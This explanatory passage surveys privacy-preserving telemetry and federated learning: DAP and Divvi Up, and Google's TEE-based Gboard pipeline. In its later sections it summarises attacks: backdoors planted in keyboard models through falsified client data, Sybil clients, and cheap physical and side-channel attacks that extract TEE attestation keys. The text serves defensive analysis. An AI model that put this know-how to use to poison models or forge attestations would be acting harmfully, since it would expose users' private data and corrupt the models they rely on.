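Keeping the servers independent took a lot of engineering. *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) explains that the project put one in Amazon's cloud and the other in Google's. A program in Amazon's cloud needed four exchanges of credentials to read a file in Google's, and a mistake in setting up any of the accounts could have opened a security hole. Testing was also difficult, because corrupted intermediate results look exactly like valid ones. Engineers had to build special versions of the phone software without the random flips to get predictable results.

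Apple and Google shut down exposure notifications in September 2023, according to Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications*.

### The Distributed Aggregation Protocol

ISRG used this experience to help design the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP), a general protocol for collecting statistics with two servers. It also runs Divvi Up, a service that operates one server so that the customer only has to run the other. Jones and Geoghegan (2026) write in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* that finding an independent second operator was the hardest barrier to earlier deployments.

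The best-known user of DAP is Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) gives the example of a website that suddenly becomes slow. Mozilla could investigate if it knew which site was affected, but its rules forbid collecting data that might reveal which sites a person visits. DAP lets Mozilla learn the totals without seeing individual reports.

By July 2026, Divvi Up had run in production for more than three years and processed over 4.5 billion reports, with peaks above 450 million a week. Preparing a report takes a phone or browser less than a millisecond. In *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP*, Geoghegan and Jones (2026) estimate that the second server costs about $2,000 a month at 100 million reports a week, or roughly half a cent per thousand reports.

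These figures are for counts, sums and histograms, which are tiny compared with model updates. Jones and Geoghegan attribute the speed to specialising in these functions, because computing arbitrary functions on secret shares would require far too many resources at this volume. Divvi Up's *A privacy respecting telemetry service* reports that model training with the system has reached the prototype stage, with a link to the federated-learning framework Flower.

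Neither DAP nor Prio3 was a finished standard in late October 2026. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) was at draft 20, dated 21 October. Its working group had agreed on the protocol, but the draft still needed revision and was held up by a document it refers to. The Prio3 specification by Barnes and colleagues went from draft 20 in June to draft 22 in August, and its final reviewers began voting on 18 October.

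### How trusted hardware protects an upload

A TEE replaces the second organisation with a processor. The processor computes a hash of the code it loads and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This is remote attestation, and it lets a phone verify which program will receive its data. Eichner and colleagues use it in a system that works as follows:

1. Google publishes the programs that may process the data. It signs them and records the signatures in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. An independent nonprofit runs the log.
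2. A phone receives an access policy, which states which programs may use its data and how often. It also receives a public encryption key from a service called the ledger, which itself runs in a TEE.
3. The phone checks the ledger's attestation and checks that the log contains both the ledger's code and the policy. It then encrypts its data, ties the data to the policy and uploads it.
4. A processing program in another TEE requests the decryption key. The ledger releases the key only if the program's attestation matches the policy, and it records the use.
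5. The program combines many phones' data and releases only the agreed result, such as a total with noise.

The ledger has to count uses because repetition weakens DP. If an operator could run the same program 100 times with fresh noise and average the results, the noise would fall to a tenth. Restarting after a crash can create the same risk. Suppose a training program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. The current version of the system lets the program restart from the end of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier, because an earlier restart would release the round 200 model again with different noise.

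The public log lets outsiders discover a harmful program but does not stop Google from approving one. Phones could require a second signature from an independent auditor, but as of March 2025 the production system did not require one. Its protection therefore depends on outsiders reading the published code.

TEEs also lack a trustworthy clock. The ledger is meant to delete its keys after a set time, but an operator could feed it old timestamps to keep the data readable for longer. The limit on the number of uses would still apply.

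### Why Google judged multiparty computation insufficient

Google already used secure aggregation, a form of multiparty computation, but Eichner and colleagues had several reasons to go beyond it. The best differential privacy algorithms need either secret random sampling of clients or a record of earlier noise, and both are hard to provide when the clients add the noise themselves. Secure aggregation therefore requires either accepting a less accurate model or trusting the server to add the noise correctly. Eichner and colleagues also cite difficulties with scale.

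Secure aggregation cannot hide a phone's update from a server that controls all the other participants, and a malicious server could gain that control by creating fake clients. A published program running in a TEE protects the phone even then, because it clips every contribution and adds the full amount of noise.

Eichner and colleagues describe this as robustness to Sybil attacks, but it protects only confidentiality. Fake clients can still feed the model false data.

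### Finding new words

*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, March 2025) reports the first described use of the system in Gboard. The keyboard needs to learn new words that many people type, but without revealing rare ones, such as a private nickname. Each phone uploads words missing from its dictionary. The program limits how many words one phone can contribute, counts each word across phones, adds noise to the counts and keeps only words whose noisy counts are above a threshold.

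The earlier method used local DP with $\epsilon=10$ per phone per day. It took weeks and often failed in languages with few users. The new method found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, with $\epsilon=\ln 3$, or about 1.1, per phone per week.

The two values of $\epsilon$ depend on different assumptions. The old guarantee was weak, allowing a factor of about 22,000 each day, but it held even if the server read every message. The new guarantee allows a factor of only 3, but it fails completely if an attacker breaks into the TEE and reads the words before the program adds noise.

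The threshold and the limit on words per phone also restrict malicious clients. To add an invented word to the list, an attacker needs enough devices to raise the word's count above the threshold.

### Training the keyboard in TEEs

Google has since moved model training to the same system, because phones' memory and computing power limited reliable training to models with millions of parameters. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) had already suggested that TEEs might play a larger role as the keyboard adopted generative models.

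*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates. A published Python program then does all the training in a group of server TEEs.

| | Secure aggregation | TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| What the phone uploads | A masked update | Encrypted training data |
| Where training takes place | On the phone | In server TEEs |
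| Who adds the noise for central DP | Google's server, unseen by outsiders | A published program |
| What a malicious phone can falsify | The whole update | The training data |
| What leaks if the protection fails | Individual updates | The training data itself |

Collecting the data first also improves the trade-off between privacy and accuracy, because the program no longer depends on which phones are available. With 100,000 uploads and 1,000 used per round, for example, it can wait exactly 100 rounds before using any upload again. Over 1,000 rounds, every phone contributes ten times. This even spacing reduces the noise that DP-FTRL needs. Daly and colleagues report that Gboard models now train faster and reach better accuracy with smaller privacy budgets than under the old system.

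### Could a TEE run a robust rule?

A program in a TEE can read every contribution, so it can in principle run any robust rule. Krum's multiplications for 100 updates with a million parameters are heavy to compute on secret shares, but an ordinary processor can finish them in seconds on plain numbers. The program could also keep the distances and the accept or reject decisions secret, which would avoid most of the leaks described for BREA and similar designs.

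Two difficulties would remain. A median can change a lot when one client's update changes, which increases the noise that differential privacy requires. The operator may also be able to see which parts of memory a program uses, even though it cannot read their contents. For example, when Krum copies the update it has selected, the update's location in memory could reveal which client sent it.

Large deployments do not appear to use TEEs this way. The aggregation components that Eichner and colleagues describe support only a few operations, such as clipping and noisy sums, because simple code is easier to audit. The newer keyboard system accepts any Python program, so Google could add a robust aggregation rule, but Daly and colleagues present the hardware as a way to strengthen and verify differential privacy.

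Moving training to the server still helps integrity. A malicious phone can no longer send an arbitrary update, because the TEE computes the gradients from the phone's data. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, falsified data harmed overall accuracy much less than arbitrary updates, even with ten times as many malicious clients. Central DP inside the TEE also limits how much a few clients can change the model, because the program enforces the clipping.

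Both protections have gaps. Lycklama and colleagues found that attackers can plant backdoors on rare inputs nearly as well with falsified data as with crafted updates. In the design by Eichner and colleagues, software on the phone also enforces the limit on how often the phone may upload, so a modified phone could ignore that limit and count as several clients.

### Hardware checks on the clients

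Hardware can also check the clients' work. Barnes and colleagues note that if clients run their software in trusted execution environments (TEEs), it may be reasonable to assume that none is malicious and to skip input validation. Eichner and colleagues point out that few phones have a suitable TEE. This approach therefore works better for companies and hospitals with their own servers.

An ordinary attestation shows only which code a TEE loaded at the start. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is not enough for training, because a participant might skip a step later. Its system attests each step as it runs, and each signed record contains the code and hashes of the input and output.

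Suppose a hospital promises to remove patients' names before training. One record shows that the filtering program turned dataset A into dataset B, and the next shows that the training program used B and the current model to produce an update. If the hospital trains on A instead, the dataset hash in the second record does not match the hash of B in the first, and an auditor can detect the mismatch. The server produces similar records when it combines the updates, so an auditor can also detect if it leaves out a hospital or applies the wrong rule.

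VerifiableFL runs these steps in "exclaves", protected environments that guarantee correct execution but hold no secrets. The signing key stays in separate hardware that software cannot read, so a leak from the program's memory does not help an attacker forge a record. In tests with an image classifier and the language models BERT and GPT-2, the system added less than 10% to training time. Zero-knowledge proofs of the same training would require many times more computation.

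Exclaves provide integrity without confidentiality, so a system that also needs to hide updates from the server must add another protection. Neither the records nor proofs of correct training can show that a hospital's data is true.

### Attacks on the hardware

The protection depends on secrets staying inside the processor, and researchers have repeatedly extracted them from TEEs. Many attacks use side channels, which are indirect signs such as timing or memory use. AMD's SEV-SNP, the TEE technology in Google's first deployment, does not hide which pages of memory a program accesses. Its memory encryption is also deterministic, so the same value at the same location always looks the same when encrypted, and an observer can tell whether it has changed.

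In a system for private learning, the noise is as sensitive as the encryption keys, because an operator who learns it can subtract it from the published result and recover the exact total. Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that their programs had no specific defences against side channels. Programs can hide their memory use by constantly shuffling data, but this slows them down considerably.

In autumn 2025, researchers published cheap physical attacks on server TEEs. *Battering RAM* describes a device, built for about $50, that redirects a processor's memory accesses. *TEE.fail* describes an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory. Because the encryption is deterministic, an attacker can recover secret keys from this traffic, including keys that Intel processors use for attestation. An attacker with such a key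 can make an unprotected program pass as a protected one, and phones that trust the attestation would send it readable data.

The chip makers do not promise protection against these risks. AMD and Intel responded to the physical attacks by saying that their TEEs are not designed to stop someone with physical access to the memory hardware. For side channels, AMD advises programmers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secret data.

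This reply is reasonable for a customer who rents a server and mainly fears hackers. It is less reassuring for Gboard's users, because the party they are meant to be protected from may own the machines. Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy fails only if both the TEE and the rest of the platform fail. They excluded physical attacks partly because these require great sophistication, but the 2025 results made them much cheaper. An insider would still need to reach the right machine without alerting colleagues, so privacy now depends more on the data centre's own security.

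Trust in the chip maker is harder to avoid, since every attestation depends on its keys. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announce that customers of one Google Cloud service can have Intel verify attestations instead of Google. This reduces reliance on the cloud provider but increases reliance on Intel. They also describe Apple running its Private Cloud Compute, which answers AI requests from Apple devices, in TEEs on Google's servers. Apple has therefore also accepted this kind of trust, though for using models rather than training them.

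Eichner and colleagues suggest splitting the computation between TEEs from different manufacturers, using secret sharing. An attacker would then have to break several kinds of chip, perhaps in different companies' data centres. They list this as future work, and it would bring back some of the overhead that TEEs were meant to avoid.

### What operators do not report

Deployments provide good evidence about scale and cost. They also show which assumptions organisations will accept, such as an honest server, two separate operators or a sound processor. They provide much less evidence about integrity, because operators seldom publish how often clients attack their systems. For example, it is not known how many of the 4.5 billion reports that Divvi Up processed were false.

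An operator could publish the share of reports that fail validation, but this figure would miss attacks that pass it. A phone that reports a false 1 instead of a 0 passes every check in ENPA and DAP, and an update with a backdoor can look normal even when the server can read it.

Confidentiality also makes later investigation harder. If a keyboard model starts suggesting an offensive phrase, a company with the raw updates could search them for the source. With secure aggregation, the server never had the individual updates. With TEEs, the server holds encrypted data for a limited time but can run only the programs that phones approved before uploading, so the company would have had to plan the investigation in advance. This makes it hard to settle the dispute over how many clients are malicious in practice using data from the systems that protect confidentiality best.
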